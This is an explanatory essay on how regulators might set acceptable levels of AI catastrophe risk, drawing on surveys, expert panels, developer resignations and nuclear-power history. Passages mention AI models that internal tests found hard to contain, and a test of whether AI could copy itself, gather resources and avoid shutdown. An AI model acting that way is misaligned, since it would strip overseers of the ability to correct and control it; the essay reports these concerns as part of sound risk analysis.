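More than a billion people use AI every week, and many of them tell pollsters that they fear it. Chauncey Starr's method infers people's tolerance for risk from their behaviour, so it would give their use of AI more weight than their stated fears. SmarterArticles reports that in the Yahoo News survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

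Many Australians use AI despite having reservations about it. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (Safe AI Campaign, 2026) reports a January survey of 2,010 people, in which 58 per cent used AI, but 52 per cent of those users thought it was being introduced too fast. More than half of users also thought AI companies were more likely to be pursuing profit at any cost than putting proper safeguards in place. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that half of Australians used AI regularly, although trust in it was low.

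Using a chatbot shows that a person accepts certain risks, such as getting bad advice or exposing private information. The user can avoid these risks by closing the chatbot, and gets the benefit by keeping it open. An AI catastrophe is different because it would also kill the 38 per cent of Australians who don't use AI. Their behaviour doesn't show that they accept any risk, and a user who stopped using AI would still be in the same danger.

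Suppose a billion customers sustained an AI industry with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risk fell in proportion as customers left. One person who quit would reduce the chance by 1 in 100 billion and lose all the benefits of using AI. Even someone who thought a 1 per cent risk was intolerable would have little reason to quit alone. The same person could consistently vote for a law that made everyone quit, just as a driver can support stricter pollution limits without giving up their car.

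Even if users share moral responsibility for the AI industry's risks because they pay for the industry, as a defender of Starr's method could argue, that doesn't show what risk they think is acceptable. Users appear somewhat more permissive than other people. When respondents to the Safe AI Campaign survey had to choose, 32 per cent of users leaned towards minimal rules, compared with 22 per cent of all Australians, although using AI may not be the cause.

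Political priorities are a better test, because a government can reduce a danger that one consumer cannot. In the poll Jain describes, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. While 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause extinction, a quarter of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2 per cent who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected it, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but they suggest that believing AI will probably end humanity hardly affects what people want from politicians.

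Jain's title attributes this to voters not caring. They might also feel that politicians can do nothing, or have more urgent problems such as rent. Many may also have ticked "likely" without believing it in the way they believe their rent will rise. If so, polls about extinction overstate how much risk people think they are living with, and their not voting on the issue is weak evidence that they accept that risk.

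### How people reason about extinction

Two sets of experiments give further reasons for caution about stated tolerances. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third thought extinction was uniquely bad, since only extinction rules out recovery.

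In the British sample, 23 per cent chose the second difference. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they described a very long and happy future for any survivors. An American sample showed the same pattern at lower levels (19, 39 and 67 per cent). Among people devoted to preventing extinction, 86 per cent chose the second difference without any prompting.

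These people were judging how bad extinction would be, not how much risk they would accept. But someone who thinks an outcome is worse will usually demand better odds, so a survey that mentions future generations might find a lower risk tolerance than one that doesn't. It is hard to say which wording is fairer. Schubert and colleagues suspect that people neglect the distant future unless something reminds them of it, which would make the prompted answers more considered. A critic could reply that the prompt pushes people towards one philosophical view.

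Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how well people use probabilities when deciding how to reduce such risks. They asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation that protects humanity and to divide $100 million among three possible disasters. Participants learned how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. Their goal was to maximise the chance that none of the three happened.

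Humanity has to survive every disaster, so the chances of survival multiply. Suppose there are two disasters, with survival chances of 4 and 40 per cent. Raising the first chance to 9 per cent gives an overall chance of 3.6 per cent (0.09 × 0.40). Raising the second to 80 per cent gives only 3.2 per cent (0.04 × 0.80), although it adds 40 percentage points rather than 5. The best strategy is to start with the disaster that has the lowest ratio of *s* to *a*, where *s* is the current chance of surviving it and *a* is how much the money would add to that chance.

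Participants rightly gave more to disasters whose risk was cheaper to reduce, but they gave too little to the most likely ones. They also spread the money too evenly. On a measure of evenness where an equal split among the three disasters scores 1.10, the best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Describing the problem in terms of survival made no difference. Showing how many times the money would multiply each chance of survival didn't help either, and 59 per cent of the people shown this failed a comprehension question, compared with about 35 per cent otherwise.

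This evidence is about how people divide a budget, so it does not show that they cannot say how much risk they would accept. Elga and colleagues recommend offering people complete plans, each labelled with the total risk that would remain. The SARA question about delay comes close to this, because respondents compared an overall risk of 5 per cent with one of 0.5 per cent without having to multiply anything.

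Australians also responded to the length of the delay in that question, since fewer supported waiting 50 years than ten. It is less clear whether they responded to the size of the risk. Researchers could test this by asking one random group whether they would accept a ten-year delay to cut the risk from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and another whether they would accept the same delay to cut it from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent. The second group would get a tenth of the benefit. If 80 per cent of both groups agreed, their answers would reflect a general wish for caution, and a regulator could not use them to set a numerical limit.

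## Are experts and developers better judges of AI risk?

If the public's survey answers are too rough to turn into a numerical limit, a regulator might ask experts instead. That would help only if experts estimate risks more accurately than other people do, which researchers have tested less often than one might expect.

### Are experts more accurate?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with lay people. They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the two groups also differed in social and demographic characteristics that affect how people see risk, so these characteristics, rather than expertise, could have caused the gaps in judgement.

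The nine studies are also too flawed to show that experts are no better than lay people. *Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) concluded that experts and the public often see risk very differently. Accuracy is harder to study than disagreement because researchers need a correct answer to compare the estimates with. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, knew of only one earlier study that had compared expert and lay estimates with actual death rates. Its 15 experts, from various fields, gave more accurate estimates than lay people.

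In a second test, Wright and colleagues found that insurance underwriters and university students were both quite good at ranking causes of death by likelihood. They questioned the common-sense assumption that experts are better at judging the size of a risk.

Experts can also be too sure of their estimates. In 1976, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven well-known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If the ranges had been as reliable as the engineers thought, and their errors unrelated, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. The engineers were all judging the same embankment, so their errors could have had a common cause. Still, this was a question in their own field and they soon learned the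 answer, whereas nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe in that way.

### Employers and disciplines

Experts also disagree with one another, partly according to where they work. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic gave the same questionnaire to 170 American toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The toxicologists knew more; many lay people treated any contact with a cancer-causing chemical as dangerous, whatever the dose. But toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Industry toxicologists were also somewhat more confident than the others in animal tests generally, but tended to be less confident when a test suggested that a chemical caused cancer.

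That looks like bias, although there is a technical reason to discount such tests. Laboratory animals receive much larger doses than people do, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) found that 78 per cent of British toxicologists thought this made the tests overestimate human risk. Toxicologists in general trusted animal tests less when the tests found cancer, whereas the public trusted them more. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) reports that 66 per cent of Canadian toxicologists thought an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicted a human's, but only 51 per cent thought that a chemical that caused cancer in animals would cause it in humans. Among the Canadian public, the figures were 60 and 82 per cent.

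Toxicologists' views were associated with their employer in both Britain and Canada. British toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes towards chemicals than those in universities. In Canada, even toxicologists' technical judgments were associated with their employer, sex and worldview. The British result is more reliable, because about 116 of the 312 respondents worked in industry, compared with about 21 of the 150 in Canada. In both countries, most members of the toxicology society did not reply.

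Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, found a similar pattern when they asked 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste. Those in universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those in business consulting, federal organisations and private laboratories, whatever their field. Life scientists also saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

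Scientists as a group were still much less worried than the public. In what appears to be the same survey, 25 per cent of scientists thought permanent storage of nuclear waste carried "extreme" or "a lot of" risk, compared with 56 per cent of the public (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*).

These surveys don't show why experts' judgments of risk vary with their employer. The same possible reasons might explain why AI experts at private companies trust the industry more than academics do. Whatever the cause, a regulator who consults experts from only one kind of employer will probably get a skewed estimate of the risk.

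Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that values influence scientists' views of risk most when the scientists are working at the limits of their expertise. Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe is working at the limits of their expertise.

### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected such estimates with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the rest of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The anonymity makes them less likely to defer to a famous colleague. The 272 panel members came from 37 countries, and all had worked on AI or its risks or published research on the subject. The panel answered three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and 214 members completed all three.

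The researchers divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, the experts split 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would take new precautions, and once assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective ones. Without new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, it stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and did not fall below 5 per cent for any.

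The table shows four of the five risks that the experts rated most severe. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or hacking, that could cause mass harm through misuse or by accident.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions (%) | With practical precautions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 12 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 12 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0 | 11 |
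| Competition between developers or states | 16.6 | 7 |

A "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. American regulators usually value preventing a death at around $10 million or more, so $100 billion in losses equates to about 10,000 deaths. An expert thinking about money therefore had a much milder event in mind than one thinking about deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms grouped at each level may not be equally severe.

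The percentages for separate risks don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. That chance would be at least 85 per cent if the 18 risks were independent, but it could be as low as about 22 per cent if a single disaster counted under every heading. The researchers didn't ask for a combined figure, and they think the catastrophes are probably correlated.

The experts also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. Most expected harm near the middle of the scale, but they "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe. The average for dangerous capabilities has a margin of error from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, but that range doesn't measure how far apart the experts were. They still disagreed after two rounds of reading one another's reasons.

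The way the researchers recruited the panel may have raised its estimates. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered. People worried about AI are more likely to study its dangers and to answer a survey about them. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the panel's.

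The panel sounds much more alarmed than the AI researchers in the London survey, most of whom thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. The surveys asked different questions, and their results don't contradict each other. Even so, a government could seek reassurance from people who build AI or a warning from people who study its dangers, and in either case truthfully say it had asked the experts.

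### What experts disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in experts' arguments. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, with the premises behind each, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They then used software to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic, looking for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

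The table shows the average percentage of disagreements of each kind. Disagreements over definitions make up most of the remainder.

| Topic | Causes | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40 | 26 | 19 | 11 |
| Jobs | 38 | 48 | 8 | 7 |
| AI companionship | 42 | 11 | 7 | 33 |

(The 33 per cent counts all disagreements, and the other figures count only root disagreements.)

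Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, illustrate the first row. LeCun expects AI to become powerful gradually, which would leave time for countermeasures. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system, and that humanity wouldn't get a second chance if control failed. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, so Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two don't disagree about values.

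Values and definitions seem to matter more in arguments about AI companions, because people can agree that a chatbot reduces loneliness and still disagree about whether it offers a real relationship. But causes are the largest category there too. The larger role of values and definitions could also be due to chance, since there are only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the topic.

If experts mostly disagree about causes and forecasts, research could eventually bring them closer together. However, the podcast is a poor source for finding disagreements about risk tolerance, because two people who call extinction unacceptable may still tolerate different chances of it, and an interviewer may never ask. Values can also divide people who share a forecast. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs, but two of their four root disagreements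 were about values, including whether the job losses call for urgent government action.

In reply to a similar objection, Koçak and colleagues say that their software also reconstructs unstated premises, including 42.5 per cent of the premises about values. That helps when an argument depends on an unstated value, but it can't show how a guest would have answered a question nobody asked.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project in which 22 participants with opposing views discussed the issue directly. The "concerned" group, all specialists, gave a median 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), gave 0.12 per cent. After long discussions, neither group had moved much towards the other.

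The participants also looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm to humanity from AI over that period at 30 per cent and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent, so part of their disagreement was about when harm would come.

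A regulator who can't wait for the answer has to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of about 170. If the law allowed a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the risk from AI development would be well within the limit on the sceptics' estimate and 20 times the limit on the other group's. For any limit between 0.12 and 20 per cent, the decision depends on which experts the regulator believes.

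### Who has forecast AI best?

A regulator could favour the experts with the best forecasting record. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, both underestimating progress. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

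Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected more progress than most people did, but still greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. He predicted a top score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 per cent by September.

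This is some reason to trust superforecasters less about AI, including those among the institute's sceptics. But anyone who routinely predicts fast progress will look accurate when progress is fast. Company leaders have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress at any time, so their good record over 18 months may not last.

Being good at forecasting AI progress doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting harm. Harm also depends on who tries to misuse a model, whether its safeguards work and how governments respond, and forecasting mathematics scores doesn't test knowledge of any of these. Forecasters can also learn from new results on AI progress every few months, but they get no regular feedback on predictions of extinction.

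Errors about AI progress are also too small to explain most of the disagreement over extinction. Suppose a sceptic's estimate of 0.12 per cent assumed a one in ten chance that anyone would build sufficiently powerful AI by 2100. If the sceptic became certain that someone would, the estimate would rise to 1.2 per cent, still about a seventeenth of the concerned group's figure. The rest of the gap would have to come from different beliefs about what the AI would do, or what people would do with it.

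### What developers know, and what they stand to gain

Developers see evidence that outsiders don't. They test models before release, watch safeguards fail and know roughly what their next model will be able to do. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that internal tests had shown the unreleased models to be hard to contain or control. An outside expert who has used only the released models may therefore be judging an older and less dangerous technology.

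Developers also have strong incentives to judge the risk favourably. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company that slows down to improve safety falls behind its rivals, while other people get most of the benefit. Their panel rated AI users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers as moderately to highly vulnerable. Yet it held developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. The researchers call this moral hazard, in which those who can prevent a harm don't bear all of its effects.

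Unlike the industry toxicologists, many employees of AI developers are worried about the risks. Axios reported that many at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

A few employees have left over such concerns. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* covered the resignation and reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he considered current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned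 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. In response to the Axios story, it said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. That is a reasonable point, since staff can misuse an internal model, thieves can steal it, and it can act in ways its developers did not intend. But the same risks are a reason to worry about models the companies already use internally.

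A warning from someone who gives up a well-paid job to make it deserves more weight than reassurance from someone whose income depends on the company. But resigning only shows that a person is sincere, and their estimate may still be wrong. Worried employees may also be more likely to talk to reporters, and the "many" who are said to be worried could be a small share of the staff. If worried people keep leaving, surveys of the remaining staff will look more reassuring even though the danger may not have changed.

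The dissent shows that developers have no single judgment for a regulator to defer to. People with access to much of the same evidence disagree about whether a release would be safe, and senior managers decide whose view prevails. Outsiders can't tell who is right while the companies keep that evidence private. Independent inspectors with full access could at least check the facts, which would partly address Eve's distrust of the company.

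### Why a better estimate does not set a limit

If experts agreed with Ana's estimate, that would persuade Ben, who thinks the risk is higher, but not Carla, who tolerates less risk. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The percentage came from their panel, but the judgment that it is too high comes from frameworks written for other dangers. Most people would probably agree that 10 per cent is too high. People could more reasonably disagree about 0.1 per cent, and knowing more about AI would not show who was right.

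Scientists differ in their tolerance for risk. In Barke and Jenkins-Smith's survey, life scientists objected more strongly than physicists, chemists and engineers to imposing risks on people who had not consented. A committee of biologists might therefore set a stricter limit than a committee of engineers, even if both used the same estimate of the risk.

Defenders of expert decisions can answer that experts know what precautions cost and which alternatives are realistic. That knowledge matters because Ana's choice between releasing now and waiting three months depends on whether better safeguards would cut the chance of an accident to 1 in 5,000, which engineers are best placed to judge. But engineering can't determine how much benefit justifies a death among people who never agreed to the risk.

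In the toxicology surveys in Canada and Britain, researchers asked people whether "decisions about health risks should be left to the experts". They used the answer to measure how hierarchical a person's worldview was, rather than treating it as a technical judgment.

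## What does nuclear power show about public fear and safety limits?

In the 1950s and 1960s, governments left most decisions about nuclear power to experts, and much of the public later came to fear it far more than the experts did. Supporters argue that this fear led to excessive regulation and needless closures, which wasted money and led to deaths. Critics answer that it exposed dangers and institutional failures that the experts had played down. There is good evidence for both claims, partly because they concern different decisions.

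### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps in the cooling system failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

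The containment building at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radiation, and the average dose to people nearby was smaller than that from a chest X-ray. Kasperson and colleagues thought the release was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, greater public opposition and less use of reactors worldwide.

The social amplification framework describes how an accident that did so little physical harm could have such large effects. In the first stage, information about the accident spreads through what Kasperson and colleagues call "stations", such as scientists, regulators, newspapers, campaign groups and friends. Each passes on some of what it receives, leaves out the rest and adds an interpretation. Concern tends to grow when coverage is extensive, when experts contradict one another, and when reports are dramatic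 or evoke powerful images, such as mushroom clouds.

Three Mile Island had most of these features. According to one report, a hydrogen bubble could blow the top off the reactor within two days. Officials did not know much more than the public. The chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said he and the state's governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions", according to a later account in The Washington Post.

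In the second stage, people interpret the information using mental shortcuts, their own values and cues from their social group. They also consider whether the accident is a sign of worse to come, and may start to avoid a place or product associated with the danger. Their reactions have further effects, such as lost sales and new rules, and other people react to those in turn. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, which may have increased the physical danger because these are the riskiest phases of operation.

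The process can also make people worry less, as with smoking or radon gas in homes. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society distorts, which makes it hard to say whether a particular reaction was excessive. They also left open whether the framework could ever predict which accidents would cause a large reaction.

### Why a harmless accident can be bad news

An accident that kills nobody can still give people good reason to think a technology is more dangerous than they had thought. The US government's reactor safety study had put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Suppose that before the accident, someone was 90 per cent confident in that figure but thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the true figure was 1 in 1,000.

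American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 2.5 per cent on the official figure and 39 per cent on the higher one. After the accident, the probability that the higher figure is correct becomes:

(0.1 × 0.39) ÷ (0.1 × 0.39 + 0.9 × 0.025) = 0.63

This person's overall estimate of the chance of a meltdown should therefore rise more than fourfold, even though nobody died.

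By the same reasoning, fear should fall as safe years accumulate. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, which would reduce the probability that the higher figure is correct to about 4 per cent. But the industry improved its training, instruments and procedures after 1979, so its later record doesn't prove that the official figure was right at the time.

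### What closing reactors cost

Coal causes nearly 25 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity, oil more than 18 and gas nearly 3, according to Canary Media's *Chart*, which uses data from the research site Our World in Data. The site's figure for nuclear power is about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy*. Powering a town of that size with coal would cause about 25 deaths a year, compared with about one every 33 years with nuclear power.

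Nuclear power's death rate depends on disputed estimates of Chernobyl's death toll, but even a high estimate leaves it below the rate for gas. Some critics expect up to 60,000 people to die of cancer because of the accident. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so that toll would amount to 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, about a fifth of the rate for gas.

These figures suggest that replacing a working reactor with a coal plant leads to more deaths. Strict safety rules helped to produce this record, though, so it is not evidence that regulators could have relaxed them without more accidents.

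Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity in the years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant data to estimate what would have happened without the closures. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, costing society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Their 2019 draft put the cost at about $12 billion, so the estimate is sensitive to the method.

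Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation of the size of that overestimate can start from an accident cost of €300 billion, well above the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on that scale. At that rate, the ten or so reactors that Germany closed had a 1 in 750 chance of such an accident each year. Closing them would save €0.4 billion a year on average, and the closures cost 7 to 20 times that.

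Ana's rule, which demands extra benefit for risks people did not choose, wouldn't justify the closures, because people don't choose to breathe coal smoke either. A supporter of closure could believe that German reactors were much more dangerous than average, which is a factual claim. Or they could give far more weight to a death in a disaster than to one from pollution, which is a difference in risk tolerance.

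The evidence from Japan is less consistent. Nuclear power supplied about 30 per cent of the country's electricity before the Fukushima accident, and by May 2012 every reactor was offline. Electricity prices rose, and the government urged people to use less air conditioning. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) estimated that the higher prices would cause more deaths nationwide in four years than the accident. Their toll for the accident was 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, plus a projected 130 from radiation.

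He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found that extreme temperatures caused more deaths in regions with higher targets for saving electricity, and estimated that the saving campaigns led to about 7,710 premature deaths a year. But Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues (2017), in *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*, found that heat-related deaths fell by 5 to 9 per cent in the 15 prefectures that cut their electricity use most.

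Kim and colleagues compared the years before and after the earthquake, up to 2012, so their result could reflect other changes, such as people taking more care in hot weather. He and Tanaka's comparison between regions handles that problem better, but the conflict between the two studies still makes the figure of 7,710 uncertain. The German result is more reliable because burning more coal almost certainly harms people's health.

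None of these studies measures the cost of stricter safety rules, which is what people usually mean by "overregulation". New rules were one reason American reactors became much more expensive to build in the 1970s and 1980s. But public fear can explain only part of the industry's decline. Utilities had begun cancelling orders years before Three Mile Island because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing was expensive.

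### What the experts had missed

In January 1979, after the critical review of the reactor safety study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened about ten weeks later. The study had identified small leaks and operator error as major dangers, but regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. A valve similar to the one that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the manufacturer had not passed on its engineers' warnings to other operators.

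The Three Mile Island accident could also have been worse. Power Magazine's *The Communications Failures Lessons of Three Mile Island* reports that a simulation of the same conditions ended in a total meltdown. The public was mostly wrong about how much harm the accident did, but had good reason to doubt that the people in charge understood the plant.

The regulator's lack of independence contributed to the Fukushima disaster. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but the plant's defences were designed for a wave of less than 6 metres. TEPCO ordered more research instead of building a higher wall, and gave the regulator the new figure four days before a wave 13 to 15 metres high struck the plant.

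Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that regulators had served the industry instead of supervising it. The government then created a more independent regulator. The United States had a similar conflict of interest until 1974, when Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

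A Japanese citizen who shared Eve's distrust in 2010 would have been right, although nothing in the official risk estimates showed this. This also makes the first closures easier to defend, because it was reasonable to keep reactors offline until a new regulator had checked them. That reason was weaker ten years later, when most of the reactors were still shut.

People who distrust the institutions behind a technology may still want to keep using it. In one survey of residents near Three Mile Island, most wanted nuclear plants to keep running with better safeguards, even as their trust in the government and utilities continued to fall in the three years after the accident.

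### Similar fears, different policies

Public fear alone does not determine nuclear policy. When Paul Slovic and colleagues compared France and the United States in the 1990s, people in both countries saw nuclear power as very risky. Yet France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, and the United States about a fifth.

The French respondents had more trust in the experts and officials who ran the industry and were more likely to think their country needed nuclear power. The political systems also differed. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government had one state-owned utility build dozens of reactors to a few standard designs. In the United States, many companies ordered reactors, and opponents could challenge each one in hearings and in court. These explanations are hard to separate with only two countries to compare.

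An early experiment suggests that beliefs about benefits matter a great deal. In *The Determinants of Attitude Formation*, Otway and Fishbein (1976) questioned 30 people at an American energy research institute and compared the ten most favourable to nuclear power with the ten least favourable. The table shows how true each group thought various statements were, from −3 (probably false) to +3 (probably true).

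| Nuclear power... | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| is good value for money | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| provides essential benefits | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| improves the quality of life | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| creates harmful waste | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| can affect many people at once | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Both groups believed in the dangers, but only supporters were convinced of the benefits. Opponents therefore resembled Dev more than Ben. They were also somewhat like Carla, because they considered waste and harm to large numbers of people worse than supporters did. The sample was tiny and unusually well informed, but the much larger German survey of attitudes to AI produced similar results.

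### Who agreed to host the waste?

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and governments have tried different ways of choosing where to bury it. The US Congress planned to compare several sites, but in 1987 it ordered the Energy Department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. Nevada formally objected in 2002, and Congress overruled it. The state continued to oppose the project until the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. The country still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants.

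Finland gave the local council a veto over hosting a nuclear waste repository. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept one, which the country has since built. In Sweden, after two northern municipalities rejected the idea in referendums in the 1990s, the nuclear industry's waste company eventually chose Östhammar. Its council agreed in 2020, and the Swedish government approved the project in 2022.

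The Nordic approach worked better, but the sites differed in more than consent. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear plants, so residents knew the industry and many depended on it for work. Nevadans knew nuclear technology mainly from bomb tests. The result also depends on who has the veto, because officials in the county around Yucca Mountain supported the repository that their state opposed.

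### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like nuclear power, AI could cause a catastrophe, and the people who understand it best often work for companies that profit from it. The American centre that tests AI models is part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business, much as Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted reactors. An AI accident that hurt nobody could therefore reasonably cause alarm if it showed that developers or regulators did not understand a model.

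Nuclear engineers could trace the steps from a failed pump to a melted core and estimate the likelihood of each. Their estimates were uncertain, but critics could examine them one by one. But AI has no equivalent accident model, and experts still disagree about what would cause a catastrophe.

A reactor changes little over decades, so each safe year is evidence about the next. Developers replace AI models within months, and a new model may have abilities that the old one lacked. A long record without disaster is therefore weaker evidence about the next AI release.

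Caution also has different downsides for nuclear power and AI. When Germany closed reactors, coal plants with known health effects replaced much of their output. If a company delays an AI model, people can usually keep using the previous one, so they lose what the new model would have added. That loss could be small or could include a medical discovery that saves many lives, and it is much harder to measure than the health effects of coal.

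Hardly anyone operates a reactor, but more than a billion people use AI. Kasperson and colleagues note that direct experience can make a risk seem smaller, as it does with driving, or larger, as with floods. Using a chatbot every day might make people less afraid of AI in general without teaching them anything about its worst dangers.

AI also has no clear counterpart to Eurajoki. People who live near a proposed nuclear waste repository can vote on it. The industry can compensate them, and it can look for another site if they refuse. The risk of a catastrophic AI accident would fall on people everywhere, so no single council could accept it on their behalf.

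## What do genetically modified crops show about objections that are not about harm?

A nuclear reactor can kill people, so fear of reactors is at least partly about harm. Objections to genetically modified (GM) crops are harder to explain this way, because many Europeans rejected the crops although scientists found no extra danger in eating them. Scientists make these crops by changing a plant's genes directly, for example by adding a bacterial gene that makes maize poisonous to insect pests.

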